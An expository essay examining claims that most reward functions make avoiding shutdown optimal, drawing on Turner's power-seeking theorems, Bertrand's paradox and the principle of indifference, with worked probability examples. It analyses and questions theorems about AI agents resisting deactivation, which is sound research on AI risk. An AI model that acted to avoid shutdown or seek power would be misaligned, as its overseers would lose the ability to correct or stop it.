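# "Most reward functions": how the answer depends on the way reward functions are described

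## Random reward functions and the claim about "most" of them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. Some arguments about the risks of advanced AI rest on the claim that most reward functions make a certain behaviour the best one available. The usual example is avoiding shutdown. Turner (2022) writes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, that "most reward functions have optimal policies which avoid deactivation".

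There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" has to be defined by a measure, which assigns sizes to sets of reward functions, rather than by counting. A measure of total size one is a probability distribution. Choosing the distribution is the hard part, but once it is chosen, "most" can mean "with probability above one half".

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. In Pac-Man, a state is a game screen and an action is a push of the joystick.

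The states, actions and transition probabilities, without the rewards, make up the environment. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) assigns a reward to each pair of state and action. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the paper on which most later theorems of this kind build, assigns a reward to each state alone. With n states, a reward function is then a list of n numbers, written r.

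A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule could also depend on the whole past, but Belomestny and colleagues note that there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

Comparing policies requires adding up rewards over time, and the total may be infinite if the agent runs forever. One solution is discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, a reward two steps away is worth a quarter of the same reward now. At γ = 0.99, it is worth about 98 percent. The other common solution is to take the average reward per step over a longer and longer run. Anything that happens only once then has no effect on the average, which depends on where the agent ends up. An optimal policy earns the most reward attainable under the chosen criterion.

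### Why researchers ask about most reward functions

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as survival or resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. For example, an agent that makes paperclips and one that proves theorems both do better if nobody switches them off.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the thesis, Thorstad (2026) separates Bostrom's statement into two claims. The first is that certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Thorstad thinks the second is much harder to establish. For example, money would help with many of a person's goals, but it does not follow that the person would rob a bank, because they also care about other people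 and the law. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) distinguishes three formal versions of instrumental convergence of different strengths.

For a long time the arguments for the thesis were informal, and many people found them unconvincing. Some AI researchers objected that the worry projects human drives onto machines. According to Thorstad, theorists turned to theorems because the informal arguments had failed. A theorem about MDPs assumes nothing about human psychology, so if it shows that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, the projection objection no longer applies to that particular claim.

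But a theorem about optimal behaviour needs a reward function, and nobody knows what goal a future agent will have. Turner and colleagues therefore hold the environment fixed and treat the reward function as the unknown. Someone might know where a system will operate but not the exact bonuses its designers will add to its reward during training, or the system might not exist yet. In either case, one can put a distribution over reward functions and ask how often each action is best. Their Pac-Man example keeps the rules of the game but discards the score. Being caught by the ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while moving away leaves thousands of other places where the agent can settle. Under average reward, dying at once is best only for reward functions that rank that screen at least as high as everything else the agent could reach.

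Such a result concerns goals, so applying it to agents requires a further premise about which reward functions real systems end up with and how well they optimise them.

### The off/on environment

A much smaller environment shows how the calculation works. The agent begins in a state called Start and chooses "off" or "on". At the second step it picks one of three actions. If it chose "on", the three actions lead to three different final states, A, B and C. If it chose "off", all three lead to the same final state, O, which represents shutdown. The agent then stays in its final state for ever.

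The agent passes through a halfway state between the two choices, either the one for "off" or the one for "on". There are seven states in all, so a reward function is a list of seven numbers.

The discounted visit distribution of a policy, written f, records how much time the agent will spend in each state, with a visit t steps from now counting γ^t. In symbols,

f = Σ γ^t E[e(s_t)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

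where s_t is the state at step t, e(s_t) is a list with a 1 in that state's place and 0 everywhere else, and E is the expected value, which is needed only if chance affects where the agent goes. In the off/on environment nothing is left to chance. At γ = 0.9 the agent is in Start once, with weight 1, and in a halfway state once, with weight 0.9. It is in its final state from step 2 onwards, with weight 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1.

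| Plan | Start | Halfway (off) | Halfway (on) | O | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, then any action | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on, then action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| on, then action 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| on, then action 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

The value of a policy is the dot product of this list with the reward function, V = f · r, which is the sum of each state's weight times its reward. Suppose O has reward 0.6, A 0.2, B 0.9 and C 0.4, and the other three states have 0. Then "off" has value 8.1 × 0.6 = 4.86, and "on" followed by action 2 has the highest value, 8.1 × 0.9 = 7.29. The environment affects these values only through the rows of the table, and the goal only through r, so we can fix one and vary the other.

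At γ = 0.9, each row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). The final state's share of the row is γ², which is 81 percent at γ = 0.9, 98 percent at γ = 0.99, and approaches 100 percent as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues use this limit to define average reward, multiplying f by (1 − γ) and letting γ go to 1. Belomestny and colleagues instead average directly over the run, and assume that under any given policy the agent's long-run pattern of visits is the same wherever it starts. That assumption fails if an environment has a shutdown state that the agent cannot leave, so the limit definition is the right one here.

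If the criterion is average reward, only the final state's reward counts, so "off" is optimal exactly when O's reward is at least as large as each of A's, B's and C's.

### One chance in four

The optimality probability of an action is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it when the reward function is drawn at random from a stated distribution. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The rewards are then independent and identically distributed (IID), and any two states have the same reward with probability zero.

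There are 4! = 24 ways to rank the four final states from best to worst. Since the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, all 24 rankings are equally likely. O comes first in 3! = 6 of them, so "off" is optimal with probability 6/24 = 1/4, and "on" with probability 3/4.

An integral gives the same answer. If O's reward is x and rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, each of the other three falls below x with probability x, so all three do with probability x³. Averaging over x gives ∫ x³ dx from 0 to 1, which is 1/4. With k final states behind "on" instead of three, the integrand is x^k and the result is 1/(k + 1). With 99 such states, the probability that "off" is best is 1/100. This is why most reward functions are said to favour staying on.

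The uniform shape plays no part in this. Any other continuous distribution gives 1/(k + 1) too, provided every state's reward comes from it independently, because the argument uses only the order of the rewards. The other conditions do matter. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin. Ties are now common, and "off" is optimal with probability 9/16 while "on" is optimal with probability 15/16. The two add up to more than one because in half of all cases both are optimal. Nor would the figure survive a distribution that treats the states differently. If O has reward 1 and every other state 0, with certainty, then "off" is optimal with probability 1. Turner and colleagues use the same device on their own example, and grant that what optimal policies tend to do seems to depend on one's prior beliefs. (Their way out is to count permutations of rewards among states.)

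Discounting also changes the figure. Suppose all seven rewards are IID and continuous, and the rewards of the halfway states count. As γ approaches 0, only the next state matters, and either halfway state is equally likely to have the higher reward, so "off" is optimal with probability 1/2. At γ = 0.5, the probability is 0.325 if the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and close to 1/3 if the distribution has such a long tail that the largest reward usually outweighs all the others combined. The shape of the distribution therefore matters once rewards at different times add up. The figure of 1/4 applies when only the final state's reward matters.

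### What "uniform" means

In this literature, a uniform distribution over reward functions usually means that each state's reward is drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A reward function on n states is then a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the probability of a set of reward functions is the set's volume. In the off/on environment, the points at which O has the highest reward of the four final states fill a quarter of the cube.

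Drawing reward functions uniformly from a cube involves a choice of limits and a choice of axes. The rewards need limits because the space of all lists of n real numbers has infinite volume, so no uniform distribution over it exists. The particular limits don't matter here, since stretching or shifting every reward by the same amount preserves their order. The choice of axes needs more care. The cube has one axis per state, and the position along an axis is that state's reward.

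A parametrization is a choice of coordinates that identifies each reward function in some class. One parametrization uses a number for each state, which is the reward there. Another describes each state by a few features, such as how much energy the agent has left, and uses a weight for each feature, so that the reward is the weighted sum of the features. Changing the parametrization gives the same reward functions different coordinates, but doesn't change the rewards or which policy is optimal for each reward function.

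Changing how reward functions are described can change what "uniform" means. Take a single state with reward r between 0 and 1, and describe the same reward by its square, q = r². If r is uniform, the reward is below 1/2 with probability 1/2. If q is uniform, the reward is below 1/2 whenever q is below 1/4, which has probability 1/4. Both distributions are uniform, each in its own coordinate, but they assign different probabilities to the same event. In several dimensions, a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is uniform in another only if the conversion between them scales all volumes by the same factor.

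Translating a distribution into new coordinates is easy to confuse with choosing a new distribution. If someone translates a distribution and corrects for the stretching, every probability stays the same, but if they declare the distribution uniform in the new coordinates, they have picked a different one. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) face the same issue in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, where they fix the reward function and put a uniform distribution over environments, meaning over the transition probabilities, to measure how much an optimal policy reveals about its surroundings. They point out that the entropy of a continuous quantity, a measure of how spread out it is, can depend on the coordinates, and they state their result as mutual information, which does not. Since a change of prior could still affect the result, they argue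 separately that it holds for any prior that stays the same when the actions swap labels.

Turner and colleagues call the uniform distribution on the cube the maximum-entropy distribution. It is the most spread-out distribution on the cube when spread is measured in state rewards.

The 1/4 partly reflects the off/on environment, since "on" keeps three final states within reach and "off" only one, and the figure is the same for every continuous distribution that is independent and identically distributed (IID) across the list of states. But that list is part of the description. Turner's blog post *MDPs are not subjective* addresses a similar objection, that what looks like one final state might be a million states that merely seem alike to us, in which case optimal policies would tend to head for it. The post replies that we can't choose the states at will, because the way an agent encodes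 its observations, together with the dynamics of the task, fixes the model. The claim about a million hidden states can therefore be false, and the post says it is false in Pac-Man. This reply covers only the list of states. The 1/4 also depends on how probability is spread over the rewards assigned to those states, which the encoding and the dynamics do not determine.

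## Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference

Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal has no reason to favour one reward function over another. Under the principle of indifference, possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. This would settle which distribution to put over reward functions if the principle always gave a single answer, but in 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a series of problems in which it gives several.

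### Equally possible cases

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that we are equally undecided about each case. A die has six faces, so each gets a probability of 1/6. The economist John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference in 1921. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, points out that we also have a physical reason to expect each face equally often, because the die is a near-perfect cube and someone rolls it vigorously. The principle leaves out this physical reason and relies only on the absence of any reason to prefer one face.

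Scientists soon used the principle outside gambling. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, a history and critique of the principle, recounts a calculation that Daniel Bernoulli made in the 1730s. The six known planets all orbit within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator. Bernoulli treated every tilt up to 90 degrees as equally likely, and the planets as independent, so the probability of such an alignment by chance was (1/12)^6, or about 3 in 10 million. The naturalist Buffon used similar assumptions to calculate how often a needle dropped on a floor with parallel lines would cross one of them. When the lines are two needle lengths apart, the probability is 1/π, and experiments agreed with this. Buffon's result is more impressive than Bernoulli's because anyone can check its prediction.

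### A chord at random

A chord is a straight line segment joining two points on a circle. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle of radius R, with its corners on the circle. What is the probability that a random chord is longer than the triangle's side? (Bertrand asked for the probability that it is shorter, but later writers turned the question round.)

A chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(R² − d²). The triangle's side has length R√3 and lies at distance R/2 from the centre, so a chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes closer to the centre than R/2. There are at least three ways to pick a chord at random.

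- **Random endpoints.** Pick two points at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one of its corners is at the first point. The three corners cut the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than the side if the second point falls on the arc opposite the first, which has probability 1/3.
- **A random point on a radius.** Pick a radius in any direction, pick a point uniformly along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than the side if the point is on the inner half of the radius, which has probability 1/2.
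- **A random midpoint.** Pick a point uniformly inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer than the side if the point falls inside a concentric circle of radius R/2. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand commented, in Norton's translation, "None of the three is wrong, none is correct, the question is badly posed." He thought the instruction to choose at random is insufficient when there are infinitely many cases.

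The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), would rule out the midpoint method. All diameters have the same midpoint, the centre, so the method gives the set of diameters probability zero, which Shackel finds objectionable for such a large and continuous set. But diameters also have probability zero under the other two methods, so his objection would rule those out too. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, avoids the difficulty by asking only about chords that are not diameters, which leaves the three answers unchanged.

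### The cube factory

Van Fraassen gives a simpler example. A factory makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that a cube has a side of at most 1 cm? If side length is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 cm, the answer is 1/2. But such a cube has a face area of at most 1 cm², out of a possible 4 cm², so if area is uniformly distributed, the answer is 1/4. Its volume is at most 1 cm³, out of a possible 8 cm³, so if volume is uniformly distributed, the answer is 1/8.

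One formula accounts for both the cubes and the chords. The density of a quantity is its probability per unit of length. Suppose that y = g(x), where g is smooth and either always rises or always falls. A short interval of width dx around x corresponds to an interval of width |g′(x)| dx around y, and the two must have the same probability, since they describe the same event. Hence

p_X(x) = p_Y(g(x)) · |g′(x)|.

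If y is uniform, the density of x is proportional to |g′(x)|, the steepness of the conversion. So x is uniform as well only if the steepness is the same everywhere, which means g is a straight line.

For the cubes, let x be the side as a fraction of the maximum, and let y = x^k, with k = 1 for length, 2 for area and 3 for volume. If y is uniform, x has density k·x^(k−1), and the probability that x is at most 1/2 is (1/2)^k. For the chords, let x be the distance from the centre as a fraction of the radius. The part of the circle within that distance of the centre has a fraction x² of the total area, so a uniform midpoint makes x² uniform, just as a uniform face area does for the cubes. If the endpoints are random, the angle between the chord and the radius to one of its ends is uniform. The sine of that angle is x, which gives the last row of the table.

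| What is uniform | Density of x | Probability that x is below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the cube, or point on the radius | 1 | 1/2 |
| Face area of the cube, or midpoint in the circle | 2x | 1/4 |
| Volume of the cube | 3x² | 1/8 |
| Endpoints of the chord | 2/(π√(1 − x²)) | 1/3 |

The earlier example of a reward whose square is uniform belongs in the second row. Since k need not be a whole number, one can choose it to give any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

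### Red or not red

The principle also fails when no quantity varies continuously and the formula does not apply. Keynes's example is a book whose cover we have not seen. We have no more reason to expect the cover to be red than not red, so red gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2, and the probabilities of these three colours alone add up to 3/2. The contradiction arises because the cases can be listed coarsely (red, not red) or finely (red, black, blue and so on).

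The two failures are easy to confuse because many examples, such as colour, contain both. Norton compares light with wavelengths from 400 to 500 nanometres and light from 600 to 700. The intervals are equally wide in wavelength, but they cover 150 and 70 terahertz in frequency, so equal probability per nanometre is unequal probability per terahertz. This failure comes from a nonlinear change of coordinates. The failure with "red" and "not red" does not, and it would remain if there were only ten colours.

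When possibilities can be listed in more than one way, the usual repair is to apply the principle only to the most finely divided list. A card is either a spade or not, but "not a spade" divides into hearts, clubs and diamonds, while "spade" cannot be divided further by suit. Keynes made this argument, and *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a draft defence of Laplace's definition, discusses it. The repair works for a pack of cards but not for colours, because any band of the spectrum can be divided into narrower bands without end.

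The repair can fail even for a finite set of cases. Norton describes a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares and columns of the same sizes. If someone has chosen a square, we have no reason to prefer one row to another, so each row gets probability 1/5. The top and bottom rows are single squares, both in the middle column, so that column gets at least 2/5. But we also have no reason to prefer one column to another, which would give the middle column 1/5. A defender of the principle can instead assign 1/13 to each square, but this makes the longer rows more probable.

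The finest list can also make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose someone draws two balls from an urn containing black and white balls in unknown proportion. Keynes gave equal probability to the four possible sequences of colours. The probability of black on the second draw is then 1/2 even if the first ball was black. Likewise, after 99 black balls in a row, the probability that the hundredth is black would still be 1/2. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap instead gave equal probability to drawing no, one or two black balls, which raises the probability of a second black ball to 2/3. In the 2012 draft, the first ball is put back and the three possible contents of a two-ball urn are treated as equally likely, which gives 5/6. Numbering the two balls and treating the four ways of colouring them as equally likely gives 3/4 instead. IID rewards are like Keynes's sequences, because finding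 out that one state has a high reward does not change the probabilities for any other state.

Both failures can occur with reward functions. In the off/on environment, "off is best" has probability 1/2 if the two cases are "off is best" and "on is best", but 1/4 if the cases are the four final states. The 1/4 can also depend on the choice of coordinates. Squaring every reward would leave it the same, because only the order of the rewards matters, but coordinates that mix the rewards of different states, or transform them differently, can change it.

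### Jaynes and the straws

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that Bertrand's question has one right answer. The question does not specify the observer's viewing direction or the circle's size or position, so a definite answer, if there is one, cannot depend on any of these. Jaynes pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor and asked which distribution of chords stays the same when any of the three changes.

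Rotation only shows that the direction of a chord is irrelevant and that its distance from the centre is what counts. Scaling restricts the answer much more. Let F(s) be the probability that the chord's midpoint lies within a fraction s of the radius from the centre. Now draw a smaller circle with the same centre, a times as large. The straws that cross it are exactly the ones whose midpoints lie inside it. Among these, the share with midpoints within a fraction s of the smaller radius is F(as)/F(a). If size makes no difference, this must equal F(s), so

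F(as) = F(a) · F(s).

The solutions have the form F(s) = s^q for some positive q, and the probability of a chord longer than the triangle's side is (1/2)^q. Random endpoints do not give a power of s, so scaling rules them out, but it allows both the radius method (q = 1) and the midpoint method (q = 2).

Translation invariance fixes the value of q. If the circle is moved by a distance b, a straw at distance r from the old centre is at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new one, where θ is the angle between the direction of the move and the line from the old centre to the chord's midpoint. Per unit of distance and angle, the density of straws is proportional to r^(q−1) around the old centre, and translation invariance requires it to be proportional to |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) around the new one. The two agree for all straws only if q = 1, so the probability is 1/2.

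Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a 5-inch circle. The chord lengths from the 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution. Jaynes's explanation was that any other distribution of straws would look different on different circles, and a person who can't reliably hit the circle is surely not skilled enough to produce such differences.

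Drory shows that this argument, though good for straws, does not settle the question about chords, because the same three symmetries give the other two answers if we pick chords differently. Suppose each straw turns freely on a dart. We throw the dart, and wherever it lands in the circle, we rotate the straw until the dart is at the chord's midpoint. If the circle moves, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes. Translation symmetry now requires equal areas to have equal probability, so q = 2 and the answer is 1/4. Or suppose someone stands at the centre, spins a needle, walks in the direction it points until reaching the circle, spins again and draws the chord in that direction. The two angles do not depend on the circle's size or position. Since nothing fixes the zero direction for either spin, both angles are uniform, and the answer is 1/3.

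Shackel similarly objects that Jaynes's translation argument needs one straw to cross many circles at once, a feature of tossing straws that is absent from Bertrand's question. The requirement that the problem look the same under translation becomes a mathematical condition only once someone specifies what stays in place while the circle moves.

Symmetry works somewhat better for the cubes, but only if the range of sizes excludes zero. If the unit of length is irrelevant, multiplying every length by a constant should not change the probabilities. Van Fraassen shows that this leads to the log-uniform measure, which gives an interval from a to b the size log b − log a. For cubes with sides between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that the side is below 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or 0.631. Using face area, which ranges from 1 to 9 cm², doubles both logarithms, so the probability that the area is below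 4 cm² is also 0.631. But an interval that reaches down to zero has infinite size, so the method cannot answer the original question about cubes of up to 2 cm.

The log-uniform measure also fails for a mixture of wine and water. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of liquid, with at least 1 cc of each. The probability that at least half is water is 0.267 if we apply the measure to the proportion of water, and 0.5 if we apply it to the ratio of wine to water. The answers differ because converting the proportion into the ratio involves addition, and the measure is unaffected only by multiplication and powers. Jaynes conceded that the method has no clear application to wine and water, and suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can have all the symmetries at once.

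### One question or several

Shackel calls Jaynes's approach the well-posing strategy because it tries to show that the question has a unique answer. The alternative, the distinction strategy, is to argue that Bertrand conflated several questions and that the principle answers each of them. Its main defender is Louis Marinoff, who argued in a 1994 paper that "at random" means nothing until one specifies how the chord is produced. He distinguished seven versions and allowed that there might be infinitely many.

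Van Fraassen had already objected to this kind of reply. The principle was meant to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one, and if we have to be told which quantity is uniform before we can use it, we no longer need it. The 2012 draft responds with the example of a factory dial, marked from 0 to 4 square centimetres, that sets the face area of the next cube. Someone who knows about the dial still doesn't know the probabilities, and needs the principle to get the answer of 1/4. This is correct, but the paradox concerns people who have no such facts about the machine.

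One could also apply the principle of indifference to the possible machines themselves. Shackel calls this meta-indifference and argues that it raises the same problem one level up. Averaging over distributions requires choosing a distribution over them, and there are many to choose from. For the cubes, equal weight on the length, area and volume factories gives an average probability of 7/24, or about 0.29, while treating the exponent k as an unknown number, uniform between 1 and 3, gives about 0.27.

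Shackel concludes that the distinction strategy fails and that there is no reason to think the well-posing strategy can succeed, although it may be impossible to refute for good. The case against Marinoff is the weaker half, because it assumes that random choice in general exists, so that Bertrand's question is a single question even with no method specified. Marinoff's defenders can deny this, and Shackel grants that the question is finely balanced at one stage of the argument. But the outcome is much the same for anyone who needs a distribution. If Marinoff is right, they have to say which question they are asking, and the principle of indifference does not determine which.

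Later defenders of the principle have tried to avoid the choice. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, maintain that the problem has a unique solution once it is stated unambiguously and one applies indifference at the level where the randomization actually happens. Their approach therefore requires an identifiable random process.

Another dispute is whether Bertrand's methods cover all the chords. Darrell Rowbottom argued in 2013 that each one draws from only part of the full set, and Dominic Klyve replied that they reach every chord but may favour some. Rizza, in *A study of mathematical determination through Bertrand's paradox*, sides largely with Rowbottom and proposes to count the chords directly. Rizza uses a system of infinite numerals in which a part is always smaller than the whole, so one can divide the number of favourable chords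 by the number of all chords, as with a die. But Rizza notes other ways of giving sizes to infinite collections. In one of them, the even numbers and the multiples of three can be equally numerous, depending on how one labels them, while Rizza's system makes the even numbers more numerous. So one would also need a reason to prefer one system of counting.

### Ignorance without a probability

Norton gives up a different assumption, that treating possibilities alike means giving them equal probabilities. Norton still accepts the other part of Keynes's principle, that we should treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to distinguish them. In Norton's account, if we are completely ignorant, every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible has the same degree of support, written I. Suppose two coins are on display and we know nothing about how they got there. "Exactly one head" has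 support I, and so does each of the two ways to get it, such as heads on the first coin and tails on the second. Nonzero probabilities could not all be equal here, because the probability of exactly one head is the sum of the other two.

On this view the paradoxes disappear, since support does not change when we refine a list or switch from wavelength to frequency. Norton also mentions a milder alternative, declining to compare the support for outcomes that exclude each other. Either proposal is a reasonable description of knowing nothing at all, but neither gives any meaning to the claim that "off is best" or "on is best" holds for most reward functions, because the two either both have support I or are not compared.

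### What a defender has to supply

The principle can be made consistent, but it then gives fewer answers. In *The Principles of Probability*, Swanson (2025) builds a formal logic in which indifference means roughly that if swapping some names leaves all the background assumptions unchanged, it must leave the probabilities unchanged too. For a point on a circle, this gives the uniform distribution, because rotating the circle doesn't change the assumptions. For an unknown number c between 0 and 1, such as a single unknown reward, it places no restriction on the distribution.

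Adding a definition can be enough to produce an answer. If we define a second number, d = 1 − c, and treat the two names as interchangeable, the distribution of c must be symmetric about 1/2. With a different formula for d, the interval from 0 to 1/3 has probability 1/2. Swanson argues that the new name changes the problem, because we now have two numbers and no longer know which was the original.

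A defender of the principle of indifference therefore needs a reason, in each new case, for using one list of possibilities or for treating certain changes as making no difference. For card players, the pack's original order should not matter because someone has shuffled it, and if it does matter, we conclude that the shuffling was poor. Jaynes relied on the tosser's lack of skill. For reward functions, the obvious candidate is the symmetry of swapping rewards among states, and its defender needs a reason to think that whatever produces an agent's goal treats those states alike.

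## Changing the coordinates of reward

Suppose everyone agrees on the list of states and on where each action leads. There are still many ways to put a reward function into numbers. One can record the reward of each state, the square of that reward, its difference from the reward for shutdown, or a weight for each of a few features. Drawing uniformly from one set of numbers instead of another can reverse which option "most" reward functions favour. (Splitting or merging the states raises separate problems.)

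### The scale of reward

In the off/on environment under average reward, the 1/4 for "off" depends only on the ranking of the final states, so it stays the same if we square every reward or apply any other strictly increasing function to all of them.

This works only if we record every state's reward in the same way. Suppose we record O's reward by its square and the other three directly, and make all four recorded numbers uniform between 0 and 1. By the one-variable formula, O's reward then has density 2x. The other three all fall below x with probability x³, so "off" is best with probability ∫ 2x · x³ dx = 2/5. If we use the k-th power instead of the square, the probability is k/(k + 3), which can take any value strictly between 0 and 1.

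Even applying the same transformation to every state's reward matters when an option's value is an average over several states. Suppose an agent chooses between an absorbing state, which it can never leave, and a forced cycle, in which it alternates forever between two other states. The cycle has to be forced because, as Turner and colleagues point out for a similar example, an agent that could stay in either state would never do strictly better by alternating. If the absorbing state's reward is x and the rewards in the cycle are y and z, the cycle's average reward is (y + z)/2.

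The ranking of the three rewards determines which option is better in two thirds of the cases. If x is the highest, the absorbing state is better, and if x is the lowest, the cycle is better. Each of these has probability 1/3. If x is in the middle, the absorbing state is better only when x is above the midpoint of y and z, and the ranking alone does not determine whether it is. The probability that the absorbing state is better is therefore between 1/3 and 2/3, and its exact value depends on the scale.

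Let each state have its own number u, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the reward is u, the probability is 1/2, because replacing every reward r by 1 − r leaves the distribution unchanged and reverses the comparison.

Now let the reward be r = −ln(1 − u). The probability that r exceeds t is then e^(−t). For given y and z, x exceeds their average with probability e^(−(y+z)/2), and since y and z are independent,

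P(x > (y + z)/2) = (E[e^(−y/2)])² = (∫ e^(−t/2) e^(−t) dt)² = (2/3)² = 4/9,

with the integral running from 0 to infinity.

Finally, let r = ln u. All rewards are now negative, and −r has the same distribution as r in the previous case, since u and 1 − u are equally distributed. Changing every sign reverses the comparison, so the probability is 1 − 4/9 = 5/9.

The difference comes from the tails of the reward distributions. The formula −ln(1 − u) occasionally gives a very high reward, while ln u occasionally gives a very low one. The cycle has two states, so under either formula it has two chances of getting an extreme reward.

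The choice of coordinate changes the probability even without the logarithm's unlimited range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and r² is uniform, the probability is 1 − E[((y + z)/2)²] = 19/36. If √r is uniform instead, it is about 0.459.

| Uniform quantity | Reward in terms of u | Probability that the absorbing state is better |
|---|---|---|
| r | u | 1/2 |
| 1 − e^(−r) | −ln(1 − u) | 4/9 |
| e^r | ln u | 5/9 |
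| r² | √u | 19/36 |
| √r | u² | 0.459 |

On two of these scales, most reward functions favour the absorbing state, and on two others, most favour the cycle. An extremely long upper tail brings the probability close to 1/3, and an extremely long lower tail brings it close to 2/3.

The same arithmetic applies to a gamble, since a coin toss between outcomes worth y and z has expected value (y + z)/2. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines a randomly generated utility function, which gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, by general conditions on its distribution. The main condition is that permuting the outcomes leaves the distribution unchanged. If there are no ties, this symmetry implies that the probability that a sure outcome beats a coin toss between two others is between 1/3 and 2/3. It doesn't determine which of the two usually wins, because that depends on the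 scale, which the definition leaves open.

Averages over reward functions also depend on the scale. Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by how much reward an optimal agent can expect from there on, averaged over the distribution of reward functions. For a very patient agent in the off/on environment, this comes to 3/4 after "on" and 1/2 after "off" if rewards are uniform. If the squares of the rewards are uniform, the figures are 6/7 and 2/3, so the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.19. The order stays the same for any continuous IID distribution, because the best of three rewards is on average higher than a single one. Without the IID assumption, the order can change too. Turner and colleagues note that a distribution that rewards only the terminal state gives that state the most power.

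### Weights on features

In practice, reward functions usually depend on a few features of a state. Suppose a robot in an orchard can shut down, pick an apple or pick a pear. If the features are the numbers of apples and pears picked, the three options have feature vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A reward function gives apples a weight w₁ and pears a weight w₂, so the options earn 0, w₁ and w₂.

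The range of the weights now matters, because shutdown always earns 0. If both weights are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is never best. To favour neither liking nor disliking fruit, we can use a rotation-symmetric distribution, which looks the same in every direction. For example, we can draw both weights independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero.

If an option is best for some weights, it is still best when we multiply all the weights by the same positive number, so the weights that make an option optimal form a cone. With two features, the cone is a wedge with its tip at zero, and its probability under a rotation-symmetric distribution is its angle divided by 360°.

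Shutdown is best when both weights are negative. These weights form a 90° wedge, so the probability is 1/4. Picking an apple is best when w₁ is positive and larger than w₂, which is a 135° wedge with probability 3/8. Picking a pear is also best with probability 3/8.

Suppose a second programmer describes the same orchard by the number of apples and the total number of fruit, x and x + y. An apple has the vector (1, 1), a pear has (0, 1) and shutdown has (0, 0). With weights v₁ and v₂, an apple earns v₁ + v₂ and a pear earns v₂. Both programmers can express the same reward functions, since w₁ = v₁ + v₂ and w₂ = v₂. But in the second programmer's coordinates, shutdown is best when v₂ and v₁ + v₂ are both negative, and the weights that satisfy this form a wedge of 135°. If the distribution over (v₁, v₂) is rotationally symmetric, shutdown is best with probability 3/8.

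Plotted as points, the three feature vectors form the corners of a triangle. The wedge of weights that favours a corner has an angle of 180° minus the triangle's angle at that corner. The triangle's angle at shutdown is 90° in the first description and 45° in the second, so the wedge that favours shutdown is 90° in the first and 135° in the second.

Any angle is possible. If the second feature is y + kx, shutdown has probability

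1/4 + arctan(k)/360°,

with the arctangent in degrees. Total fruit is k = 1, which gives 3/8. Pears minus apples is k = −1, which gives 1/8. As k grows the probability approaches 1/2, and as k becomes very negative it approaches 0. It can't exceed 1/2, because if shutdown is better than both kinds of picking for some weights, it is worse than both when we reverse the signs, and a rotation-symmetric distribution favours neither set of signs.

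Changing the units alone can change the probabilities. If the first programmer records apples by weight, at 100 grams each, the vector for picking an apple becomes (100, 0). The probability for shutdown stays at 1/4, but the apple's rises from 0.375 to 0.498 and the pear's falls to 0.252.

Linear recoding changes the sizes of the cones but not which options have one. Suppose the robot could also damage the trees, which counts as (−1, −1). Shutdown would then lie inside the triangle formed by the other three options. Whatever the weights, at least one of the others would be at least as good, so shutdown would have probability 0 under every continuous distribution and in every linear recoding.

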